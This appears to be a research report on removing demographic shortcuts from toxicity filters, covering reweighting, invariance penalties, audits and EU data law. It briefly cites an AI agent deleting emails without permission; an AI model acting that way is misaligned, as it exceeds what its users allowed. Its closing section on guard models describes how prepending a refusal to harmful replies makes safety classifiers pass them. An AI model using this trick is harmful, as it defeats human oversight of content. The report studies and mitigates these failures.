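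Jo and colleagues measured the effect of random labelling errors on the bird photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for different shares of wrong training labels.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with true groups | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

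AFR gives more weight to examples on which a first model has a high loss, much as environment inference relies on a first model's errors. Group DRO was given the true groups and still lost 38 points, so noise does a lot of damage even when the groups are correct. KNN-RAD first uses similar examples to correct labels, which works badly when the errors are concentrated in the rare groups. Its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. Toxicity labels may well have errors concentrated in this way, given how raters treated dialect tweets in Sap and colleagues' experiment.

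POTER, Jo and colleagues' own method, gives more weight to training examples that resemble correctly labelled examples from the rare groups. It doesn't use losses to select examples. It was the most robust method in these tests, but it needs a validation set with reliable labels and group labels. Jo and colleagues tested the effect of noise only on images.

*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) selects examples by the model's uncertainty instead of its errors. A model can be confident about a mislabelled comment and still have a high loss on it, so uncertainty may separate such comments from real exceptions to the shortcut. According to Jo and colleagues, this method requires training the full model twice and tends to do worse when the labels are clean.

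Difficult comments cause a similar problem even if every label is correct. A good reference model will still misclassify many sarcastic attacks that contain no hostile words and many comments that quote insults to criticise them, so hostile wording will predict the label less reliably among its errors than elsewhere. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, neutral mentions of a group accounted for only a minority of each service's false flags, so an environment made from one service's false flags would consist mostly of comments it misjudged for other reasons.

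## Does the invariance penalty add anything to simpler methods?

There is little evidence that the invariance penalty adds anything to simpler methods on toxic comments. On CivilComments, giving toxic comments more weight in training achieves most of the improvement that more complicated methods do. Developers with group labels for a small set of comments can retrain the filter's last layer on that set. In an experiment with bird photographs, an invariance penalty improved accuracy measured before such retraining but made no difference to accuracy measured after it. The result before retraining is more relevant to developers who have no group labels.

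### Giving more weight to a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a method that starts, like EIIL, from the errors of an ordinary classifier. A developer trains this classifier only briefly, then trains a second one from scratch, counting each of these errors several times:

minimise over f: u · (total loss on the errors) + (total loss on all other examples)

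The number u is the extra weight. In the earlier example with 10,000 comments, the first classifier flags every comment that mentions the group and makes 1,500 errors. The table shows the scores the second classifier would then give.

| Comment | u = 1 (ERM) | u = 5.67 | u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile wording and a mention | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Mention only | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Hostile wording only | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
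| Neither | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

At u = 5.67, the 1,500 errors together count as much as the other 8,500 comments. The mention then has no predictive value, so the filter relies on wording alone. At u = 20, the filter treats a mention as a sign that a comment is harmless. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses hostile comments about the group and flags comments that have neither cue.

An invariance penalty could help here. If the errors form one environment and the other comments form a second, IRMv1 with a very large λ gives the scores in the middle column however the developer weights the two environments. Just train twice gives those scores only with the right u, and Liu and colleagues needed a validation set with group labels to choose u.

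On CivilComments, just train twice raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.3%, close to Group DRO's 69.9%. But it probably gave extra weight mostly to toxic comments, rather than isolating a demographic shortcut. The method upweights the comments that its first classifier gets wrong. These errors included 96.9% of the worst group, which made up 7.8% of the errors and 0.9% of the training data, so the first classifier must have been wrong about roughly 11% of all training comments. Since 11.3% of the training comments are toxic, it had probably learned to call almost every comment harmless, as EIIL's reference model did on the same data.

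*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compares methods under equal conditions, and its results support this reading. Idrissi, Arjovsky (first author of the original IRM paper) and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and used group labels to choose among them. The table shows their results on CivilComments.

| Training | Group labels in training? | Worst-group accuracy |
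|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 61.3% |
| Toxic and harmless comments balanced by weight | No | 67.5% |
| Just train twice | No | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% |
| Groups balanced by weight | Yes | 72.0% |

Just train twice took almost twice as long per pass through the data as balancing the labels and did no better. Balancing the labels doesn't weaken the shortcut, though. In the training data, the odds of toxicity are about 2.3 times as high for comments that mention any of the eight identities, and giving all toxic comments the same extra weight leaves that ratio unchanged. Balancing the groups breaks the link between mentions and toxicity, so the difference between 67.5% and 72.0% roughly measures how much removing the shortcut adds on this benchmark.

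### Reweighting without any group labels

Distributionally robust training without demographics repeatedly finds the examples with the highest current loss, say the worst 10%, and minimises the average loss on only those. If every group makes up at least 10% of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average for the worst 10%. The developer doesn't need to know the groups, but the worst 10% changes constantly during training and tends to include mislabelled examples. When Liu and colleagues tried a version of this on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was only 60.5%.

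*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) trains two models against each other. The classifier minimises a weighted loss, while an "adversary" sets the weights to make that loss as large as possible. The adversary takes each example and its label as input. In the experiments it was a simple linear model, so it could raise the weight of a broad category, such as harmless comments with an identity word, more easily than the weight of scattered labelling errors.

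The researchers tested this method on income, law-school and reoffending records, not on text. They measured AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. AUC for the worst-off group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 on income and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law-school records, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 on reoffending. The gains are small, but the researchers chose all settings without group labels, which is rare among rival methods. Random labelling errors still reduced the method's accuracy.

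### Retraining only the last layer

The methods discussed so far retrain the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that this is often unnecessary. In one experiment, a network was trained with ERM on bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images without backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

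Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps every layer except the last and trains a new last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from each group. On CivilComments, this raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% and lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. DFR can't recover information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that useful features can disappear before the last layer, and that retraining on features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

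Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) needs no group labels for the retraining itself. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the data and retrain its last layer on the other 20%, with these weights:

weight of example i ∝ β · exp(−γ · p̂ᵢ)

Here p̂ᵢ is the probability that the first model assigned to the correct label, β balances the labels, and γ sets how strongly errors count. If γ is 4 and the first model gives the ERM scores in the table above, a harmless comment that only mentions the group (p̂ = 0.35) gets about 11 times the weight of one with neither cue (p̂ = 0.94).

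AFR reached 68.7% on CivilComments. Across five datasets, it took 6% longer to train than ERM on average, compared with 205% longer for Just Train Twice. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to choose γ, but five labelled examples were nearly enough for this on the bird photographs.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the best possible weights for the examples in a set of portraits. They trained a neural network to balance the groups using only the first model's predictions and the correct labels, but it couldn't balance them completely. Any method that reweights examples using this information alone has the same limit. An invariance penalty doesn't require balanced groups, so it might do better with the same information, but they didn't test one.

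### Published results on CivilComments

*ProME* compares published worst-group accuracies according to how many group labels each method uses. The table gives a selection.

| Group labels used | Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 55.6% |
| None | XRM with Group DRO | 72.2% |
| Validation data, to choose settings | EIIL | 67.0% |
| Validation data, to choose settings | Just train twice | 69.3% |
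| Validation data, to choose settings | AFR | 68.7% |
| Validation data, also to train the last layer | DFR | 70.1% |
| Validation data, also to train the last layer | ProME | 78.7% |
| All training data, and validation data to choose settings | Group DRO | 70.0% |
| All training data, and validation data to choose settings | Groups balanced by weight | 72.0% |

The results come from different papers with different procedures, so small differences mean little. ERM scores 55.6% in this table, but it reached 74.0% in the XRM paper when human group labels were used to choose the settings. That is higher than every entry in the table except ProME's.

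ProME is also the only method in the table trained with an invariance penalty on these comments, since the EIIL entry used Group DRO for its final training. Its lead of 6.5 points over the next best method initially appears to be strong evidence for such penalties.

### ProME with and without the penalty

ProME represents each example as a list of numbers and averages these lists for each label, giving one "prototype" for toxic comments and one for harmless ones. The margin of an example measures how much closer it is to the prototype of its own label:

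margin = similarity to own label's prototype − similarity to the other prototype

ProME splits the data into two environments at the median margin. If the 1,500 exceptions to the shortcut among the 10,000 comments had the lowest margins, the mention would agree with the label for 70% of comments in the low-margin environment and 100% in the other. ProME saves several versions of the network while training it with the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. It retrains each version's last layer as DFR does, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on those data.

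To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers changed one at a time and tested each version on the bird photographs. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Variant | Before retraining the last layer | After |
|---|---|---|
| ProME | 78.85% | 90.34% |
| Without the invariance penalties | 72.95% | 90.71% |
| Environments split by loss instead of margin | 81.15% | 91.59% |
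| Environments from a separate, frozen model | 68.95% | 90.60% |

Removing the penalties lowered the score by 5.9 points before the last layer was retrained, but did not lower it afterwards. Splitting by ordinary loss worked slightly better than splitting by ProME's margins at both stages, though the final differences are within the variation between runs. On CivilComments, with a shortened training schedule, the variants differed by up to 9.98 points before retraining and by only 0.34 afterwards. The penalties are therefore unlikely to explain ProME's lead there.

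Group labels for the retraining matter much more. Retraining only the last layer of ProME's bird-photograph network gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.80% with balanced training data and 92.48% with balanced validation data. The smallest group has only 56 training examples, and the network had already seen them.

The first column is the relevant one for a developer without group labels, who can't retrain the last layer in this way. It suggests that the penalties can help, but the test removed IRMv1 and V-REx together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. ProME also uses group labels to monitor worst-group accuracy during training, so the figures may be better than such a developer could achieve. The 78.85% is well below the 88.1% that *ProME* lists on the same photographs for XRM with Group DRO, which used no group labels and no invariance penalty.

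Other kinds of penalty may be more useful when group labels are available. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalise a classifier for relying on differences between groups that have the same label, and combine this penalty with a worst-group loss. On the bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 91.2%, against 78.6% for Group DRO, but on coloured digits the lead was only half a point. The method requires group labels for the training data, so it can't replace IRM when those are missing.

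### What reweighting does to the scores

Worst-group accuracy hides some side effects of the simpler methods. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, compared ERM, balancing the groups by weight, and Group DRO on 200,000 comments from the CivilComments collection. Three of the measures, which Borkan and colleagues introduced, are versions of the AUC:

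- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the chance that a toxic comment without an identity mention scores higher than a harmless comment about the group. A low value points to false flags.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the chance that a toxic comment about the group scores higher than a harmless comment without an identity mention. A low value points to missed abuse.

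Surana also measured calibration error, the average distance between the filter's scores and the actual share of toxic comments at those scores.

| Measure | ERM | Groups balanced | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, gay and lesbian people | 0.801 | 0.917 | 0.896 |
| BPSN AUC, Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
| BPSN AUC, white people | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC, white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
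| Calibration error, no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Additional calibration error, Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Harmless comments about white people scoring above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Both corrections made harmless comments about every group less likely to outrank real abuse, but they also made abuse about the groups harder to distinguish from harmless comments. Subgroup AUC barely changed, so the filters hadn't become better at recognising abuse within a group. The last row is the most worrying for a website that automatically deletes every comment scoring above 0.9. After balancing, it would delete about 20 times as many harmless comments about white people, even though the AUC for false flags had improved.

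Reweighting can cause such errors because it fits the scores to data in which rare groups are artificially common. IRM's condition requires a given score to mean the same chance of harm in every environment. This could be an advantage, but Surana didn't test IRM.

The corrections also affected human review. If moderators took over the 30% of comments about which the ERM filter was least certain, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Among those remaining comments, however, the error rate was still 11.4 points higher for comments about white people than for comments that mentioned no identity. With Group DRO, handing uncertain comments to moderators raised the error rate on the rest.

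Some of the calibration results are uncertain because the test data contained only 146 comments about Black people and 83 about Jewish people, and small samples inflate the calibration measure even for a well-calibrated filter. Small samples can't explain why balancing nearly tripled the gap for Black people on the same comments. The Group DRO results are a weaker test of the method, because comments without an identity mention kept 83% of the weight in training.

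### Repairing the data instead

If the shortcut is a known word, developers can remove its correlation with harm from the training data, for example by copying each comment, swapping the identity word and keeping the label. In the two-forum example, if every comment gets a copy with the mention added or removed, the mention agrees with the label exactly half the time, and ERM gives it no weight. But the label has to remain correct after the swap. A sentence that repeats a harmful stereotype about one group may be odd but harmless when it names another.

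Adding harmless sentences that contain the affected words, as Dixon and colleagues did and OpenAI still does with templates, avoids that problem. Both approaches need a list of words, so neither is easy to apply to a dialect.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested automatic corrections on 86,000 tweets. One correction trains the filter together with a second model that is given only suspected shortcuts, then discards the second model. Because the second model already accounts for those shortcuts, the filter should learn less from them. When the second model was given only swear words, the filter's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Its false positive rate for tweets that neutrally mention a minority rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, so weakening one shortcut may have strengthened another.

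Their other approach kept only a third of the tweets, for example those that were hard for a model to classify. This resembles environment inference, since easy examples are often those where a shortcut works. Among the hard tweets, the correlation between neutral minority mentions and the toxic label fell from 0.045 to 0.008, and the resulting filter wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets with such mentions. The correlation for swear words fell only from 0.67 to 0.58, and the filters still flagged African American English disproportionately.

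Relabelling worked better for dialect. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label. A filter trained on the new labels showed less bias against the dialect and against Black authors. IRM can't make this correction if raters everywhere share the bias.

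The researchers present relabelling only as a proof of concept. A translation may remove something truly offensive, and the classifier that judges the translation may be wrong. The method also depends on an estimate of each tweet's dialect.

### When the penalty is worth its cost

To use an invariance penalty, a developer must choose λ, usually train several times, and often accept some loss of accuracy on familiar data. If the shortcut is a known identity word, repairing the data is more direct. If raters are biased, the labels need correcting first. A developer who can get group labels for a few thousand comments should probably use them to retrain the last layer, since in ProME's tests the penalty then added nothing.

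The case for the penalty is strongest when a developer has no group labels, doesn't know what the shortcut is, and has comments from forums that differ widely. IRM can then remove a shortcut that balancing the labels, or Group DRO with the forums as groups, would leave in place. But if the developer has to infer the environments, XRM with Group DRO is the better starting point, because it has done well on CivilComments without group labels. A useful next experiment would be to train on the environments XRM infers from these comments, once with Group DRO and once with IRMv1, and compare the false positive rates for each group.

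## How can one choose a model and check it without group labels?

Many methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings such as λ. If developers instead tune on average accuracy, the filter tends to keep the shortcut. They can check a finished filter with pairs of texts that differ only in an identity word. This takes little work, but measuring false positive rates requires real texts with labels. Since July 2026, EU law has allowed developers of ordinary AI systems to process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

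### Group labels in the validation data

Developers have to choose many settings when training a filter, such as λ, when to stop, and which reference model to use for inferring environments. They usually train many versions and compare them on validation data, which are comments held back from training. Comparing worst-group accuracy requires group labels for those comments, even if training used none.

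Much of the evidence in the previous sections, including the CivilComments results for EIIL and just train twice, depends on group labels. Park and colleagues used them to choose the final saved version of the model for every method, to keep the comparison fair. The results therefore show how well each method works for a developer who has some group labels.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that using group labels to choose a model counts as "oracle" selection when the method is presented as needing none, because the developer wouldn't have those labels. In the XRM experiments, oracle selection raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by almost seven points.

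### Three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings, and compares three rules for choosing them. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on coloured digits, averaged over the choice of test environment.

| Rule | Which version it selects | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
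| Training-environment validation | The most accurate on held-back data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-out | The settings that do best on a training environment left out of training, averaged over all such environments | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | The most accurate on data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Training-environment validation assumes that the forum where the filter will work resembles the training forums. Leave-one-out assumes that the training forums and the new one are all random draws from a wider collection of forums. The oracle rule requires labelled comments from the new forum, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They limited it to 20 settings per method and didn't use it to decide when to stop training.

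IRM had a large advantage over ERM only under the oracle model-selection rule. Changing the rule shifted IRM's accuracy by 18 points, while replacing ERM with IRM under training-environment validation made almost no difference.

The full benchmark, DomainBed, covered nine methods and seven image datasets, and involved training 45,900 neural networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the selection rules. IRM was one point below ERM under training-environment validation and 0.3 points above it under the oracle rule. That lead came entirely from the coloured digits.

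This is a poor result for IRM, but most of the benchmark doesn't test whether IRM can remove a shortcut. In six of the seven collections, the environments differ in what the images look like, for instance photographs and cartoons, but probably not in how an image relates to its label. The seventh, the coloured digits, is closer to the problem of demographic shortcuts, and there whether IRM helped depended on the selection rule.

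### Why average accuracy favours the shortcut

Validation comments from the training forums contain the same correlations as the training comments. In the two-forum example, the filter bases its decisions on the wording instead of the mention once λ is a little above 20, and its validation accuracy drops from 85% to 75%. A developer who tunes λ on average accuracy will therefore choose a value at which the filter still relies on the mention.

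Other simple criteria have the same problem. Average loss on data like the training data is lowest with ERM (λ = 0). Accuracy on the worse of the two forums is also higher with the mention, at 80% versus 75%.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that model versions with high validation accuracy often did badly on test data. It suggests that a spurious correlation in the validation data is an important reason many methods scored worse in DomainBed than in their original papers.

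Leave-one-out doesn't help with only two forums, because each trial trains on a single forum and IRM has no differences between forums to use. Suppose the developer also has a third forum of the same size, where a mention agrees with the label only 10% of the time. ERM then averages 53% on the left-out forums and IRM with a large λ averages 75%, so leave-one-out selects IRM. But the developer now needs IRM less, because a mention agrees with the label only 60% of the time across all three forums, and the yes-or-no decisions of ERM trained on all three already follow the wording.

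Average accuracy can be used to choose a model if the validation data don't contain the shortcut. Jo and colleagues tested a version of POTER that used no group labels at all and chose its settings by mean validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version. They suggest that this way of choosing settings works when the validation data represent the test data well. A company that validates its filter on comments from its existing forums can't assume that those comments will represent the ones on a new forum.

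Relying on only a few group labels can also mislead model selection. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) recommends tuning for the measure the developer cares about if there is plenty of validation data. With little data, worst-group loss is so noisy that tuning on overall loss is often more reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that when the validation data contain only two examples from a minority group, a search over many models may select one that got both right by luck. A model that is right half the time on such examples has a 25% chance of getting both right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 99.7%.

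### How many comments an audit needs

The most direct check is to draw a sample of real texts, have people judge which are harmless and which group each one concerns, and compare false positive rates. The number of harmless texts needed from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' actual false positive rates. 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

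If the filter flags 5% of one group's harmless texts and 3% of the other's, detecting the gap takes 7.84 × 0.0766 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,500 harmless texts per group. Detecting a gap between 4% and 3% takes about 5,300 per group. About 50 per group are enough for the much larger gap between the rates of 27.8% and 7.4% that *WILDS* implies for comments about Black people and Christians.

Finding the texts can take more work than judging them. If one text in a hundred mentions the group and 90% of those are harmless, a random sample must contain about 167,000 texts to include 1,500 harmless ones that mention it. Reviewing only flagged texts takes less work, but it measures the share of flags that are wrong rather than the false positive rate. As explained in the fairness section, two groups can have the same share of wrong flags but very different false positive rates.

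An audit also inherits any bias the reviewers share with the original raters. Reviewers often can't tell an author's group from the text, so auditing by author group requires asking users about themselves, and those who answer may not be typical.

### Word lists and paired texts

A list of identity words finds relevant comments quickly, but it misses comments such as "my brother and his husband came to dinner" and picks up others in which "black" describes a blanket. It also misses dialect and doesn't identify the author's demographic group. The result depends on the words chosen. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, "gay" raised scores far more than "LGBTQ+" did.

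The listed words may also be the ones that trigger the filter. Comments about gay people that avoid those words are then counted in the comparison group, although the filter wrongly flags them less often. In that case, using the list will overstate the false positive rate for comments about gay people as a whole.

With paired texts, as in the swap test by Hartmann and colleagues, the developer doesn't need to find and label real comments. The test also needs fewer texts, because it compares two versions of the same harmless sentence. Suppose the filter flags 5% of the sentences with a minority word and 3% with the majority word, and every sentence flagged with the majority word is also flagged with the minority word. About 400 pairs are then enough to detect the difference, compared with 1,500 separate texts per group.

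Such pairs could also help choose λ. In the two-forum example, with a threshold of 0.5, adding or removing the mention changes every decision of the ERM filter and none of the decisions of the filter with λ = 100. A developer could reject every version that changes its decision on more than, say, 1% of pairs, then choose the most accurate of the rest. This method uses no group labels, but the developer has to know which words to swap, so the method can't detect a shortcut nobody suspected.

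The pairs don't measure the false positive rate on real traffic, where comments about one group may also differ in topic or tone. They are also a poor test for dialect, because translating a comment between dialects changes many words at once and, like some identity swaps, may change whether the text is harmful.

### Predicting the group from dialect

A dialect predictor estimates from the words of a text whether its author belongs to a group. Its mistakes usually blur the comparison. Suppose the filter flags 6% of the harmless texts by dialect speakers and 2% of everyone else's. Of the texts that the predictor assigns to the group, 80% really belong to it, and so do 5% of the rest. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the flags, the observed rates are:

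predicted group: 0.80 × 6% + 0.20 × 2% = 5.2%

rest: 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2%

The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two shares, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A developer who knows this difference can divide the measured gap by it to recover the true gap. The audit also needs more texts, about 620 per predicted group instead of the 370 needed with correct labels.

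A poor predictor can hide the gap almost completely. Deas and colleagues found 23% purity among their predictor's most confident cases. At that purity, and with the same 5% in the rest, the measured gap would shrink to 0.7 points.

A predictor of group membership can also overstate the gap. Suppose half of the group's harmless texts are in strong dialect, which nobody else uses, and the other half are close to standard English. The filter flags 10% of the strong dialect texts and 2% of all other harmless texts, so the group's rate is again 6%. If the predictor recognises only strong dialect, the estimated gap is 8 points (10% minus 2%), twice the true gap of 4 points.

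*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in lending, where auditors often guess applicants' race from their surname and address. Such audits tend to exaggerate disparities. It breaks this bias into its sources to explain when assigning people to groups by a probability threshold overstates or understates a gap. It also proposes weighting people by their group probabilities instead. In an audit of a filter, this would mean counting a text with an 80% probability of belonging to the group as 0.8 of a text from the group and 0.2 of a text from the rest.

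The table shows the results of both methods for the two examples. The weighted method's results are calculated assuming that the predictor's probabilities are correct on average and, in the first row, that the predictor assigns a tenth of all texts to the group.

| Situation | True gap | Gap after sorting | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's errors unrelated to flags | 4.0 points | 3.0 | 1.9 |
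| Filter and predictor both respond to strong dialect | 4.0 points | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Neither method is always better. According to Chen and colleagues, the weighted method is biased to the extent that outcomes still depend on true group membership among cases the predictor cannot distinguish. The first row shows this dependence, because the filter flags the group's texts more often than other texts with the same predicted probability.

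Filters have an advantage over lenders here, because a filter that receives only the text can treat authors differently only through their words. The weighted method would be correct if the predictor used everything in the text and gave the exact probability that a harmless text with those words came from the group. Real predictors don't come close to this, and the method will understate the gap if the filter responds to features of the dialect that the predictor ignores.

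*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses quantification, which estimates a group's share of a set without relying on a decision about each member. A developer could estimate the group's share of the harmless texts the filter flagged and of those it passed, then use both estimates to calculate the group's false positive rate. This still requires some data with known groups to measure how often the group predictor is wrong.

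### What European law allows

Collecting some group labels would solve many of these problems, but data protection law restricts it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. According to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, but not gender.

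The rule covers information about identifiable people. It applies to a record of an author's ethnicity, and probably to a dialect predictor's output for a known user. It doesn't apply to an invented sentence about Muslims, and it usually doesn't apply to a note that an anonymous comment mentions Muslims, unless the comment reveals the religion of someone identifiable.

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act gave only providers of high-risk AI systems special permission to process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that permission with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The processing must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed requiring only that it be necessary, but Parliament and Council restored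 the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

The wording of Article 4a covers moderation filters, whether or not they count as high-risk. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A trained filter does this. The suspected bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A filter that blocks a minority's harmless speech plausibly meets this condition, although neither the article nor its explanatory recital mentions moderation.

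The conditions limit how a developer can use the permission:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job. A developer should therefore try paired texts first, and has a stronger case for dialect or authors' groups, which such texts test poorly.
- No other party may have access to the data, which makes it hard to involve outside auditors.
- The developer must delete the data once the bias is corrected, or earlier if the retention period ends. A permanent test set with authors' ethnicity is therefore unlikely to be lawful on this basis.
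- The developer must restrict and document access, and record why the processing was strictly necessary.

The rest of the GDPR still applies, and Article 4a creates no duty to test ordinary systems for bias. It is also unclear whether Article 4a covers two cases that matter for filters, because the AI Act doesn't apply to development and testing before a system's release, or to most open-source systems that aren't high-risk. Read literally, these exclusions could remove Article 4a's permission as well as the Act's duties, leaving developers in these cases with only the GDPR's own exceptions.

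A separate proposal would amend the GDPR, but it isn't yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council's text would allow sensitive data in AI training only if they are there incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they find where technically possible. This exception would not help a developer who wants to collect group labels on purpose.

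## Can the method be carried over to language-model filters?

In principle, the method can be carried over to language-model filters, because a guard model produces the same kind of score as a toxicity classifier. But searches of research preprints found no guard model trained with IRM or with inferred environments, so the evidence comes from related work. Guard models learn shortcuts from unbalanced training data, and training them to treat equivalent texts alike can make them more consistent. The main technical obstacle is that IRMv1's penalty almost disappears once a large model has memorised its training examples.

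### How guard models differ from toxicity classifiers

Most of the toxicity experiments used small classifiers trained on comments that people wrote and rated. Developers usually fine-tune a guard model to read a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The difference between the log-probabilities of those two words is a logit, so a developer could multiply it by w = 1 and compute IRMv1's penalty as before. This may work less well for guard models that write out their reasoning first, because a shortcut could shape the reasoning and a penalty on the verdict alone might not change it.

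Language models also write much of the training data. For *ExpGuard*, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the harmful prompts for those fields. Mistral-7B wrote the replies that comply, Gemma-3-27B wrote the refusals, and three other models assigned the labels. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, but it can create new shortcuts. If Gemma writes only refusals, for instance, a guard model can learn to treat Gemma's style as a sign of harmlessness.

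Developers often pool datasets that define harm differently. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine such datasets and relabelled all 32,460 examples using one list of 15 harms. Three language models agreed completely on 20,133 examples, and people decided the labels for the other 12,327.

A guard model's label also depends on a policy. An AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks the rules for agents, even if the text contains nothing a content policy forbids. IRM's representation therefore has to include the policy as well as the text. Otherwise, a legitimate sign of harm will look unstable whenever the policy changes.

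### A shortcut based on refusals

The clearest evidence of shortcuts in guard models concerns refusals rather than social groups. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two common training sets. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts were refusals, and all were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". Developers tend to collect harmless replies from well-behaved models, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful replies from models without safety training. Yet a reply can include a refusal and still contain harmful content.

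The researchers added a short refusal to harmful replies, left the rest unchanged, and tested nine guard models from six families. The table shows how often at least one of three refusals changed the verdict from harmful to harmless, and how often at least one of three other sentences did.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Other sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
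| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful replies before the refusals were added, so adding them could make it miss more than half of the replies it had caught. The other four models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, had rates between 6.0% and 18.1%. Smaller models were usually more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

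Aegis2 includes 5,200 added harmless replies of varied kinds, such as explanations of a risk or offers of other help. This may be why the models trained on it barely reacted to refusals, though they also differ from the other models in other ways. Dixon and colleagues similarly added harmless sentences containing words like "gay".

Feng and colleagues also repaired seven of the models without retraining them, by switching off a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut. The average rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the F1 score on unaltered replies hardly changed (75.3 before, 75.0 after). To find the components, they needed examples of the shortcut at work, so this method can't remove a shortcut nobody has noticed.

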